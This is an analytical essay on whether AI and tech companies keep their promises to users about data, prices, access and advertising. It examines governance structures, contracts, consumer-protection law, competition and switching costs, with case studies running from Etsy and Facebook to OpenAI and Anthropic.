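Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, shows how investors can push a company to drop a weak commitment. In 2012 it earned certification as a B Corp, a label the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Etsy went public in 2015. To keep the label, it would have had to become a public benefit corporation. In 2017, under pressure from an activist investor, Etsy replaced its chief executive and cut jobs, and that November it said it would let the certification lapse.

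Etsy then raised the commission it charged sellers from 3.5% to 5% in 2018 and to 6.5% in 2022. Keeping the certification might not have prevented these increases, since neither B Lab's standards nor benefit status limits fees. The lapse was still a useful warning to sellers about whose interests Etsy would put first.

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had a stronger arrangement. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the contract created an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. Unilever couldn't appoint most of the board's members, and the board could sue. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever got around this decision in 2022 by selling the brand's Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling there. The board sued, and the two sides settled that December.

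By late 2024, Ben & Jerry's independent board was back in court with Unilever, accusing it of silencing the board over Gaza. Unilever separated its ice-cream business in December 2025, and the new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, introduced term limits that disqualified the board's chair and two other members. The board had survived for 25 years and forced its owner to fight it in court, which is more than most acquired companies manage. But the owner controlled the assets and eventually changed who could sit on the board.

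Foundations that own companies outright have a better record. In Denmark, foundations control several large businesses, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often than other companies. Selection may explain some of this, since founders are more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already sound. Still, patient owners should value future customers more highly (a lower discount rate in the model of reputation), which gives them less reason to break a promise.

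Public supervision of a charitable owner can stop a lucrative deal. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company, and Wrigley offered about $12.5bn. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to protect the town that depended on Hershey, and the trustees called off the sale. OpenAI has agreed to notify California of a change of control, which gives that state's attorney general time to try something similar.

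### Whether these duties reach prices, data or access

Long-term ownership doesn't necessarily mean low prices. The foundation controlled Novo Nordisk while the US list price for a vial of its insulin NovoLog rose to about $289. The company, still under its control, announced a 75% cut in 2023, after years of political criticism and as a change in government rebate rules made high list prices more expensive to maintain.

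The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation, which owns the company that makes the Firefox browser, is a closer comparison for promises about user data. Firefox's website used to say that it had never sold users' personal data and never would. Nonprofit ownership didn't stop Mozilla from removing that promise in February 2025. Mozilla said that some laws define "selling" so broadly that it could no longer make the claim. It may well have been right about the law, and it said it still protected users' privacy.

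OpenAI's memorandum with California doesn't limit prices or advertising and has no rule about training on users' chats. The closest it comes to a promise to users is a commitment that OpenAI will continue to reduce risks to teenagers and others. It guarantees free access to OpenAI's models and API only to the nonprofit. OpenAI announced its test of advertisements in ChatGPT less than 12 weeks after the restructuring. The directors were free to consider the revenue unless an advertisement raised a safety issue.

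The same gap exists at Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's account of the filing, reports that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Executives set Claude's prices and decide who gets access, and the trust influences them mainly through the directors it picks. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against five goals it chose, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making sure everyone shares in AI's benefits. A cheap or free Claude might help share those benefits, but so might an expensive one whose profits fund medical research.

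Directors with a broad mission can nearly always justify a price rise or a new source of revenue as a way to pay for that mission. A charter would bind them more tightly if it named the specific policy and required an outside body's consent to change it. For example, Anthropic could write its advertising ban into its charter and give its Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over removing the ban.

Without such a clause, the founders' 50.1% vote can help users only indirectly. It lets the founders turn down advertising revenue without fear that stockholders will replace them, and it makes an unwanted takeover very difficult, but it would protect the founders just as well if they later decided to accept advertising.

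## Checking whether contracts and the law bind the company

A contract can cover the specific policy a user cares about, which a company's charter seldom does. Without such a contract, a company may still have to keep its word because of laws against deceiving consumers, an order from a regulator or court, or an industry-specific statute. These obligations differ greatly in who can enforce them and in the consequences of a breach.

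### What business customers can negotiate

OpenAI gives different terms to different customers, and the table compares three sets. The *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to most consumers outside Europe. OpenAI issued its standard business agreement in May 2025, and the US government's purchasing office approved the version for government agencies in April 2026.

| | Consumers | Businesses on standard terms | US government agencies |
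|---|---|---|---|
| Training on their content | Allowed unless the user opts out | Only if the customer explicitly agrees | Only if the customer explicitly agrees |
| Price rises | 30 days' notice, from the next renewal | 14 days after posting, unless an order form fixes the price | Order form sets the price |
| Material changes to the terms | 30 days' notice if they harm the user | 30 days' notice; most changes don't affect signed order forms | Both sides must sign |
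| Disputes | Mostly private arbitration, no class actions | Mostly private arbitration, no class actions | Federal procedure for contract disputes |

OpenAI's business rule on training was still in place in mid-2026, after the company had revised the agreement, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

This rule depends on bargaining power, which consumers lack. In other respects, though, a small developer who clicks "I agree" is not much better off than a consumer, and gets less notice of a price rise. A signed order form gives stronger protection, because most later changes to the terms don't apply to it. Government agencies are better protected still, because no material change takes effect until they sign it.

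Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." The company can change its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. A customer without a separate agreement can therefore rely on the rule for data it has already sent and for data it sends over about the next month, but not for data it sends after that.

Anthropic must also give 30 days' notice before ending a contract without a specific reason, much longer than the five days or less that Windsurf reported. However, Anthropic supplies its services "as available" and may suspend a customer sooner if, for example, serving that customer would materially raise its costs. If Anthropic breaks the contract, its liability is normally limited to the customer's last 12 months of fees and excludes lost profits. A start-up whose whole product runs on Claude could lose far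 more than that.

Even a negotiated term may not carry over to the next product. Some businesses had agreed with Anthropic that it would keep none of their prompts or answers, which is known as zero data retention. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days' retention for both. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that this requirement "supersedes" earlier retention commitments, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned businesses that it overrode their existing agreements. Customers could still keep zero retention on older models.

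Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gave a safety reason for the change. Some attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so the company can't detect them if it discards each conversation immediately. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised never to train on business data without explicit permission.

Customers in regulated industries still objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported in early September that Anthropic was backing away from the rule, after OpenAI had adopted zero retention for its own leading models. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers, including large banks, on a system that would store the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Until that system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models.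 According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the temporary offer also covers Fable 5.2, released in November, but the company may change or withdraw it. The customers' contracts hadn't stopped Anthropic from imposing the rule, but within three months their objections had led the company to temporarily exempt the customers it considered eligible.

### When a court overrides the promise

A contract can't exempt a company from a court order. In its business agreement, OpenAI promises to delete a customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends, unless the law requires OpenAI to keep it. The 2025 order in The New York Times's copyright case imposed such a requirement. The publishers suing OpenAI wanted chats that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles and feared that users were deleting the evidence.

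Some users asked to join the case to defend their privacy, and the court refused. In January 2026, after the duty to preserve new chats had ended, a judge upheld another order, which required OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI had fought both orders, so neither is evidence that it wanted to abandon its policy.

A promise not to store data therefore protects users better than a promise to delete it later. Anthropic's 30-day rule has the same weakness, since it lets the company keep data longer if the law requires. Customers with zero retention avoid this risk, but those who store monitoring data in their own cloud accounts could receive a court order themselves.

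### The law on deceiving consumers

A company's privacy policy may not be part of its contract with consumers, and OpenAI's terms state that its policy isn't. Americans who rely on such a policy depend heavily on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

The FTC brought its first case over a changed privacy policy in 2004, against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent. In April 2003 it started renting the information to marketers, and in June it rewrote its policy to allow this, without telling existing customers.

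Renting the data before June plainly broke the promise. The FTC also charged that Gateway had acted unfairly by applying the new policy to data it had collected under the old one. "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played," said Howard Beales, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau. The FTC's final order required Gateway to get customers' opt-in consent before sharing any data collected under the old policy. Gateway also gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting the data.

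In February 2024 the FTC applied the same reasoning to AI, warning that a company may break the law if it starts training AI on customers' data and discloses this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The warning doesn't stop a company from announcing that, starting next month, it will train on whatever users type.

Anthropic's 2025 change fits this position fairly well, because the company told users about it, asked them to decide, and left old chats alone unless users resumed them. But the switch was already on when users were asked, so someone who accepts that default and then resumes an old chat has not clearly given the express consent that the Gateway order required.

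The FTC has brought similar cases since. In 2023 it accused 1Health, a genetic testing firm, of expanding the types of companies it could share existing customers' data with, without telling them or getting their consent. 1Health agreed to pay $75,000 and to get consent before sharing health data. Because 1Health and Gateway both settled, their cases are better evidence of what the FTC will pursue than of what a court would decide.

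In March 2026, the FTC accused the dating service OkCupid of violating its own privacy policy by giving nearly three million users' photos to another company. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) identified the recipient as the AI company Clarifai, in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had been concealing this since 2014. The proposed settlement prohibits OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but IAPP (2026) reported that it included no fine. In April the FTC still listed the case as pending.

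These amounts are small partly because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. In 2021 the US Supreme Court also ended one of the agency's main ways of recovering consumers' money. The FTC's priorities change too. In 2025, under new leadership, it removed four years of business guidance from its website, including posts about AI, according to Common Dreams. The law stayed the same, and the OkCupid case suggests that the agency still pursues clear breaches. But that case brought no financial penalty and ended more than 11 years after the event, which is unlikely to deter a company that expects to profit from the data.

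### Orders that bind one company

A company that breaks an FTC order can face much larger penalties. Facebook agreed to an order that became final in August 2012, after the agency accused it of, among other things, making public some information that users had set as private. Facebook paid no penalty, but it had to stop misrepresenting its privacy controls, get users' express consent before overriding their settings, and have outsiders assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

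In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5bn penalty against Facebook for breaking that order. The agency alleged that the company had let apps collect data about users' friends despite settings that seemed to prevent this, and had used phone numbers given for account security to target advertisements.

There is a good case that the 2012 order failed. According to the FTC, Facebook removed a warning about apps' access to friends' data four months after the order became final. Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data while the order was in force, and the outside assessor later reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Two of the five commissioners voted against the 2019 settlement because they thought it too lenient. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year, and the company's shares rose when the amount leaked.

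However, the order allowed the FTC to seek such a penalty. The $5bn was more than 200 times what Google had paid in 2012 for breaking a separate FTC order. The order was more effective as a way to punish Facebook than as a way to protect users. In 2012, a company using a 10% discount rate would have valued a $5bn penalty seven years away at about $2.6bn, and at less if it doubted it would be caught.

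In 2020 a court approved a stricter order, which runs for 20 years and requires Mark Zuckerberg to certify that Meta is complying. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with this order too, which Meta disputed.

Antitrust decrees can go further and make a company give something away. In 1956 AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system, settled a government lawsuit by agreeing to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents, including those on the transistor, free of charge. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues compared later inventions that cited these patents with those that cited similar patents owned by others. They estimated that free licensing increased follow-on invention by 17% in the first five years, with most of the increase coming from young and small companies.

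"How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation" studies a 1956 consent decree that made AT&T license its existing patents for free. The paper found no increase in innovation in telephone equipment, because AT&T still bought nearly all its equipment from its own subsidiary. Free access to the patents did little for inventors who couldn't sell the equipment they made. A developer with free access to an AI model could have the same problem if the model's owner also controlled the only app store.

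The decree also kept AT&T out of the general software business, which helps explain why it licensed its Unix operating system to universities for very little. That restriction ended with the break-up of the company in 1984, and AT&T began selling Unix commercially and charging much more. The generous policy had lasted for years, but it depended on a restriction that AT&T was glad to lose.

Like such orders, OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California let officials enforce specific duties against one company, but those duties don't cover prices or training on users' chats.

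### European rules

European Union law gives users more protection against changed terms than US federal law does, and much of it applies whether or not the company made a promise:

- **Unfair terms.** Under a directive from 1993, a standard term doesn't bind consumers if it creates a significant imbalance against them, contrary to good faith. The directive's examples include a right to change the contract without a valid reason stated in it. It does not let courts judge whether a clearly stated price is fair.
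- **Changed digital services.** Since January 2022, a company that changes a continuing digital service must have a valid reason set out in the contract, and must not charge the consumer extra for the change. If the change causes more than minor harm, the consumer normally has 30 days to leave without penalty. The rule also covers many services that people pay for with personal data.
- **Notice to businesses.** Since July 2020, online marketplaces and app stores have had to give the businesses that sell through them at least 15 days' notice of new terms, and usually 30 days' notice and reasons before removing them altogether. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing this regulation because newer laws overlapped with it.
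- **Taking data elsewhere.** The General Data Protection Regulation has since 2018 let people obtain a machine-readable copy of personal data they gave a company. It doesn't require a competitor to be able to use the copy.
- **Switching cloud providers.** The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers leave and limits the notice they can demand to two months. From 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for switching.

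These rules mainly slow changes and make leaving easier. An AI company selling an API directly to developers isn't an online marketplace, so the rule on notice to businesses would probably not have helped Windsurf. The Data Act may help some AI customers, but moving their files won't make another company's model behave like the one they left.

Regulators also tend to enforce duties owed to them more readily than promises made to users. The European Commission fined Facebook for giving the Commission misleading information about the WhatsApp acquisition, not for breaking Jan Koum's promise to users that nothing would change.

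### California's law on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes one kind of published policy legally binding. Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that large developers of advanced AI must publish a framework for managing their models' risks, put it into practice and comply with it.

The law still allows a company to rewrite its framework, but the company must review it at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, according to the National Law Review. It must also publish its reasons. In February 2026, SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause development. But the law should make it harder for a safety commitment to disappear quietly, as many corporate emissions targets did.

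Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties. McGuireWoods (2025) put the maximum penalty at $1m per violation, including for false or misleading statements. Anthropic was taking in $1m about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. For a large company, the embarrassment of a public case would probably matter more than the fines, even for several violations.

### Promises that investors read

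Anthropic's planned share sale will give investors a reason to check its promises. In the United States, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For most later statements, they must prove that the company acted deliberately or recklessly.

In 2019 Facebook paid $100m to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. The commission said Facebook had told investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it already knew that someone had.

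Investors' lawsuits can protect users if breaking a promise would reduce the share price, although any damages go to the investors. This protection is weakest for promises about the future. A company that sincerely promises to keep advertisements out of its product hasn't made a false statement just because it changes its mind three years later. It takes a bigger legal risk if it repeats the promise while executives are already planning the advertisements.

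A company can reduce that risk by keeping its promises, but making fewer promises or warning that they may change is easier. Courts often dismiss claims over vague statements, such as that a company cares about privacy, so lawyers have reason to prefer vague wording. Anthropic's promise never to train on business data without permission is specific enough to create legal risk. Users can compare the wording on the company's website before and after the listing. If the promise remains, it will deserve somewhat more confidence than it does now.

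### Where the law reaches

Data-use policies get the most legal protection, and free access gets the least.

| Policy | What the law can protect | What the company can usually still change |
|---|---|---|
| Data use | Data collected under the old rules; business data covered by a contract | Rules for data collected after proper notice |
| Price | A price fixed in a signed contract; the accuracy of advertised prices and limits | The price at the next renewal |
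| Access and continuity | Contractual notice periods and refunds of prepaid fees | Whether the product continues, and for whom |
| Openness | Rights under the licence of a released version | The terms of the next version |
| Advertising | Accurate statements about current practice | Whether to introduce advertisements |
| Free use | Accurate descriptions of what is free | Whether anything stays free |

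The law does little to protect low prices and free access because courts and regulators are reluctant to decide what a company should charge. The surviving claims in *Kahn v. Anthropic* concern what the company told subscribers they were buying, not whether it charged too much. A free user would also struggle to prove a financial loss, even after relying on a promise that the product would stay free.

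A business that needs a stable price can secure one by signing an order form for two or three years. It should also ask for the same model, or an agreed replacement, for the whole term. It may overpay if prices for developers keep falling. Consumers can rarely buy anything longer than an annual plan, and even then the company may still be free to tighten the usage limits.

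## Checking whether competition and the ability to leave restrain the company

Where the law leaves a company free to raise a price or close a free tier, users' main protection is that they can go elsewhere. Competition could keep a company generous, because users who dislike its new terms will leave for a rival. It could also have the opposite effect and force the company to drop any promise that costs money, because a competitor that never made the promise can charge less or move faster.

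Anthropic's conduct in 2026 suggests that competition can both weaken a company's promises and push it to treat customers better. It dropped its pause commitment partly because its competitors wouldn't pause, and it relaxed its 30-day data-retention rule after OpenAI adopted zero retention. The large customers who objected to the retention rule could have moved to OpenAI, but the public had no contract to cancel when Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Competition should therefore best protect promises made to paying customers who can tell whether the company is keeping them.

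Competition can give a company more reason to keep its promises to users, but a price war can remove that reason. Suppose breaking a promise would bring a company a one-off gain of 100. At a discount rate of 10%, the company keeps the promise only if breaking it would cost more than 10 a year. With few rivals, it might earn 100 a year from its users and lose 8% of them by breaking the promise. That would cost it 8 a year, so it breaks the promise. With several good rivals, it might earn 60 a year and lose 30% of its users, which would cost it 18, so it keeps the promise. In a price war, it might earn only 15 a year and lose half its users, which would cost it 7.5, so it breaks the promise. These figures are invented, but they illustrate Klein and Leffler's point that a company has little reason to keep its promises if it earns little from future sales.

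### Facebook's privacy terms and its rivals

Facebook has never charged its users, so any power it gained over them would have to affect something other than the price. In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*, Srinivasan (2018) argued that it affected the privacy terms. The social media market was highly competitive at first, and Facebook attracted users partly by promising them privacy. Once its rivals had gone, it could demand far more data for the same free service, which Srinivasan called a form of monopoly rent.

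The history fits this account fairly well. In 2007, when MySpace was still a serious rival, Facebook launched Beacon, which told people's friends what they had bought on other websites. Users protested, and within a month Facebook let them turn it off. In June 2014 Facebook announced that it would use people's browsing on other websites to target advertisements, and this time it didn't reverse its decision. Srinivasan pointed out in On the Media's *The Cost of Facebook's Monopoly is User Privacy* (2020) that Google left the social media market that same month.

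That date is open to question. Google announced in June 2014 that it would close its social network Orkut, but it kept another, Google+, open to consumers until 2019. Facebook had also listed its shares in 2012, so it had investors to satisfy whether or not Google was competing with it. Facebook did not restore its old privacy terms when competition later returned. TikTok reached the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by early 2025. Facebook responded with short videos of its own, because companies compete on what users notice and few people notice how an app tracks them.

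In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, was not a monopoly. The FTC had argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. Boasberg added TikTok and YouTube to the market, since Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at friends' content. The FTC had to show that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial, so the ruling doesn't settle whether Facebook had one in 2014.

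Boasberg also rejected the FTC's argument that Meta had in effect raised its price by showing more advertisements. He reasoned that Meta was probably already showing as many as users would tolerate, so it could profitably add more only if the advertisements had become less annoying, and the evidence suggested that they had become more relevant. He acknowledged that his argument assumes the earlier level of advertising was competitive, which Srinivasan would dispute. But if Boasberg is right about how Meta decides how many advertisements to show, users' tolerance sets the limit, and the company loses money for as long as it keeps a promise to show fewer than they would tolerate.

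The trial also produced an internal Meta study that found no significant and consistent effect of users' opinion of Facebook on how much they posted or on advertising revenue. The Cambridge Analytica scandal had caused the largest fall in opinion in the company's history. The FTC took the lack of effect as a sign that users had nowhere else to go. Boasberg thought the surveys mainly measured the tone of news coverage. On either reading, users' anger at a company is a poor predictor of lost revenue.

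### Licensing a competitor

Second-sourcing, in which a seller licenses a rival to make the same product, directly addresses customers' fear of later price rises. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) shows why a monopolist might want to do this. Customers who must spend money to start using a product know that the seller can raise the price afterwards, so some will refuse to start.

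Suppose a service is worth 90 a year to a customer for two years, costs the seller 20 a year to provide, and costs the customer 100 to set up. The customer expects the seller to charge the full 90 in the second year, which leaves nothing to recover the set-up cost. The first year is worth only 90, so the customer won't sign up even if that year is free.

Now suppose the seller licenses a rival to start in the second year, and competition brings the price down to 20. The customer gains 70 that year, so the two years are worth 90 + 70 − 100 = 60 to the customer before subtracting the first year's price. The seller can charge up to 60 for the first year and earn 40 above cost instead of nothing. If setting up cost only 30, the seller could charge 60 and then 90 without a rival, and licensing one would add nothing to its profit. Farrell and Gallini reached the same general conclusion, that committing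 to later competition is profitable when set-up costs are large. Shepard (1987) made a similar argument about quality, that a competing supplier can guarantee it when a contract can't, as is often the case.

Licensing a rival protects customers only as long as the licence covers what they need. IBM wanted a second supplier for the Intel processor in its first personal computer, and Intel licensed its smaller rival AMD to make it. But Intel didn't share the design of its 386 processor, launched in 1985, with AMD, which didn't sell its own version until 1991.

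When an AI developer sells a model through several cloud companies, customers can switch clouds if one has an outage, but switching does little to protect them from a price rise because the developer still controls the price. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that closed models cost almost exactly the same wherever customers buy them, and attributed this to the developers' contracts with the clouds.

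Releasing a model's weights comes much closer to second-sourcing, since anyone with enough computers can sell access to the model. Demirer and colleagues found 14 open models that at least ten companies offered, at widely varying prices. Buyers need to check what they are getting, though. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models at competing hosts and found that price didn't reliably predict quality. One host's copy handled knowledge questions nearly normally but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. As with Intel's licence to AMD, the developer can also keep its next model to itself.

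### How easily users leave

Many people already use more than one chatbot. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), the shares of American adults who use each of seven chatbots add up to 116%, even though 56% of adults don't use ChatGPT, the most popular. But few ChatGPT users also use Claude. According to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), only 1.4% of ChatGPT's mobile users in the United States also used Claude in January, rising to 3.7% by May, while 58.3% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT in January. Most ChatGPT users who switched to Claude would therefore be new to it.

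Users can leave quickly if they are angry enough. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed a contract with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic lost its own. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States that Saturday, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use, found that people uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate in the week of 9 March, and that many appeared to switch to Claude.

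The rush to Claude slowed. ChatGPT had led in daily downloads again since 6 March, though by much less than before. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT still had more than 1.1 billion monthly users worldwide in May, although its market share had fallen to 46.4% and Google's Gemini had reached 27.7%. Apptopia concluded that Claude was growing without taking ChatGPT's mobile users. Both firms could be right, because even a small fraction of ChatGPT's users would be a large gain for Claude.

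Businesses seem to try different models more than they leave a provider. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using several models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. For most of those firms, one model still accounted for more than 90% of use. Azure mainly sold OpenAI's models at the time, so many firms that used two models were probably using two of OpenAI's.

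The same study found faster movement on OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace at some point in 2025. But its customers chose a service designed to make switching easy, and some of the movement was between models from the same company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, took almost all its early use from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

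### Prices and open alternatives

Prices for a given level of capability have fallen quickly. The quality-adjusted price index in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell much faster, by a factor of about 1,000 in two years.

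Users have to switch models to get most of these savings. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models usually keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale, and that a new version often costs the same as the old one. A customer who stays with one company's best model gets better answers for the same price. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but show no clear trend for flagship models.

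Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* offers a reason for this difference. It predicts that when a cheap open model appears, people with simple needs will switch to it and people with demanding needs will stay, so the company does best by cutting prices for those in the middle. The paper also says current pricing suggests that companies are putting growth ahead of short-term profit, in which case today's prices are partly an introductory offer. The OECD warns that the real cost of using AI may rise even if tokens get cheaper, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use so many more tokens.

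How much pressure open models put on AI companies depends on how good they are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was 93 days behind. It was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A business that can't use a Chinese model therefore has a noticeably weaker open alternative.

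The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day. (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) had reported Moonshot's promise to release the weights by that date, and Moonshot kept it.) The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag since January at four months. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Three months is probably too low an estimate for work that doesn't resemble a public test.

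Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores, yet Demirer and colleagues found that they handled only about a quarter of the text on OpenRouter in December 2025. Customers may value reliability or support, or the scores may not reflect differences that matter to them. That share may be out of date, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is a stronger competitor than anything available then.

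### What keeps users where they are

Developers can usually connect to a new model easily. Willison tried Kimi by entering a new address and key in an existing tool that works with any service accepting requests in OpenAI's format. Checking that the new model does the job is harder. A company whose agents read email, update records and write code has to test all of that again, and the OECD expects security concerns to raise switching costs further.

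Employees may not get to choose which AI service they use. In a survey by Ipsos (2026), 33% of Americans who had used AI for work in the past week used only a service that their employer paid for or provided. Their employer decides whether to leave that service, and may have bought it in a bundle with email and office software. Default assistants on phones have a similar effect. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* attributes much of the use of Google Assistant to its being the default on Android phones.

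Some people are attached to a chatbot itself, which they can't take with them by exporting their data. One in ten American adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use chatbots for emotional support. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users who missed its manner couldn't get it from a competitor, because only OpenAI had the weights.

ChatGPT and Claude both let users download their past conversations. Claude can also import what another chatbot has remembered about someone. The user asks the old chatbot to write out its memories, then pastes the text into Claude. These tools move text well and other things badly:

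| What the user has built up | What can move | What may stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| Past chats | A copy of the text | The ability to resume a chat where it stopped |
| Stored memory | A written summary | Details that the summary omits |
| Saved instructions | The wording | The results, since another model may respond differently |
| Agents and connected apps | Code and files the user owns | Permissions, settings and months of testing |
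| A familiar manner | A description of it | The model itself |

There is little good evidence on how much of an assistant's usefulness users keep when they switch to a rival. They can test this, ideally before the terms get worse, by importing their data into the rival and giving both assistants the same ten tasks from the past week.

### When protest works

Users who would rather not leave can try to make the company change its mind. Three questions help to judge their chances:

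1. Are they organised? An association or a group of large customers can negotiate, while scattered complaints are easier to wait out.
2. Do they have a usable rival, and could they move to it before the change does much damage?
3. Is revenue at risk? Protesters who pay, and could stop paying soon, have more influence than those who don't.

The table applies these questions to eight changes that users fought.

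| Change | Organised users | Usable rival | Revenue at risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity's installation fee, 2023 | Yes | Yes, for the next game | Yes | Cancelled after a year |
| New Open Game License, 2023 | Yes | Yes, with a replacement licence on the way | Yes | Withdrawn |
| Anthropic's 30-day data retention, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Eligible customers temporarily exempt |
| OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Loosely | Only in part | Some subscriptions | Restored for subscribers |
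| Meta's business terms, 2026 | Yes | No | Unclear | Paused, after courts intervened |
| OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, February 2026 | Loosely | Only in part | Little | Stood |
| Reddit's API prices, 2023 | Yes | No | Little | Stood |
| Facebook's data policy, 2012 | Yes | No | Little | Stood |

Companies gave way, at least for a time, in all three cases where the answer to every question was yes. Organisation alone wasn't enough. Reddit's users had no comparable site to move to, and Meta's publishers had no substitute for Facebook and needed the courts' help. The two GPT-4o cases differ mainly in how many people still used the model. By early 2026 few did, so OpenAI had much less to lose.

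Eight well-known cases are weak evidence, especially since it is easier to see that revenue was at risk after a company has backed down. A usable rival and revenue at risk also tend to occur together, so the table can't show which matters more. Free chatbot users usually have several rivals to choose from but no organisation and little revenue to withhold. They have the best chance of getting a change reversed when paying customers dislike it too.

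## A worked judgement: promises to keep advertising out of chatbots

Free users can seldom force a company to remove ads from a chatbot, so they depend heavily on what the company promised and what it gives up by keeping that promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised different things about ads. Older internet services made similar statements, and their record allows a rough estimate of how long each company's promise will last.

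### What earlier services said about ads

In 1998, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then students at Stanford, published the paper that introduced Google. They expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They gave the example of a search for "cellular phone", for which Google's top result was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They thought a search engine that took money from phone companies would struggle to justify showing that page. Google began selling text ads beside its results in 2000. Brin and Page had changed their approach, but they had not broken a promise, because they had only given an opinion about advertising.

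In December 2005, when a deal with AOL led people to expect more intrusive ads, Google executive Marissa Mayer promised that there would be "no banner ads on the Google homepage or web search results pages". In October 2013 Google tested large banners above the results for certain companies, including Southwest Airlines. It later dropped the test, so users still got most of what Mayer had promised.

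WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum explained its policy in a June 2012 post, "Why we don't sell ads". When Facebook agreed to buy the company in February 2014, he told users they could count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". Koum and his co-founder, Brian Acton, also had a clause in their contract with Facebook that entitled them to all the Facebook shares they were still owed if Facebook started making money from WhatsApp in ways they hadn't agreed to.

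The clause could deter Facebook only while it still owed the founders shares. When Acton tried to use it in 2017, Facebook's lawyers argued that the company was only exploring ways to make money. He left anyway, giving up about $850m, and Koum left the next year. Facebook planned ads for WhatsApp's Status feature, shelved them in 2020 and introduced them in June 2025. The ads are in a separate tab and don't interrupt anyone's messages, so what Koum said in 2014 is still true on the narrowest reading, though few users then would have expected any ads in the app.

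The messaging app Telegram promised in its early years that it would "never sell ads". In December 2020 its founder, Pavel Durov, announced that it would show ads in large public channels, because a service with nearly 500 million users needed revenue. The ads appeared in late 2021, and private chats stayed free of them.

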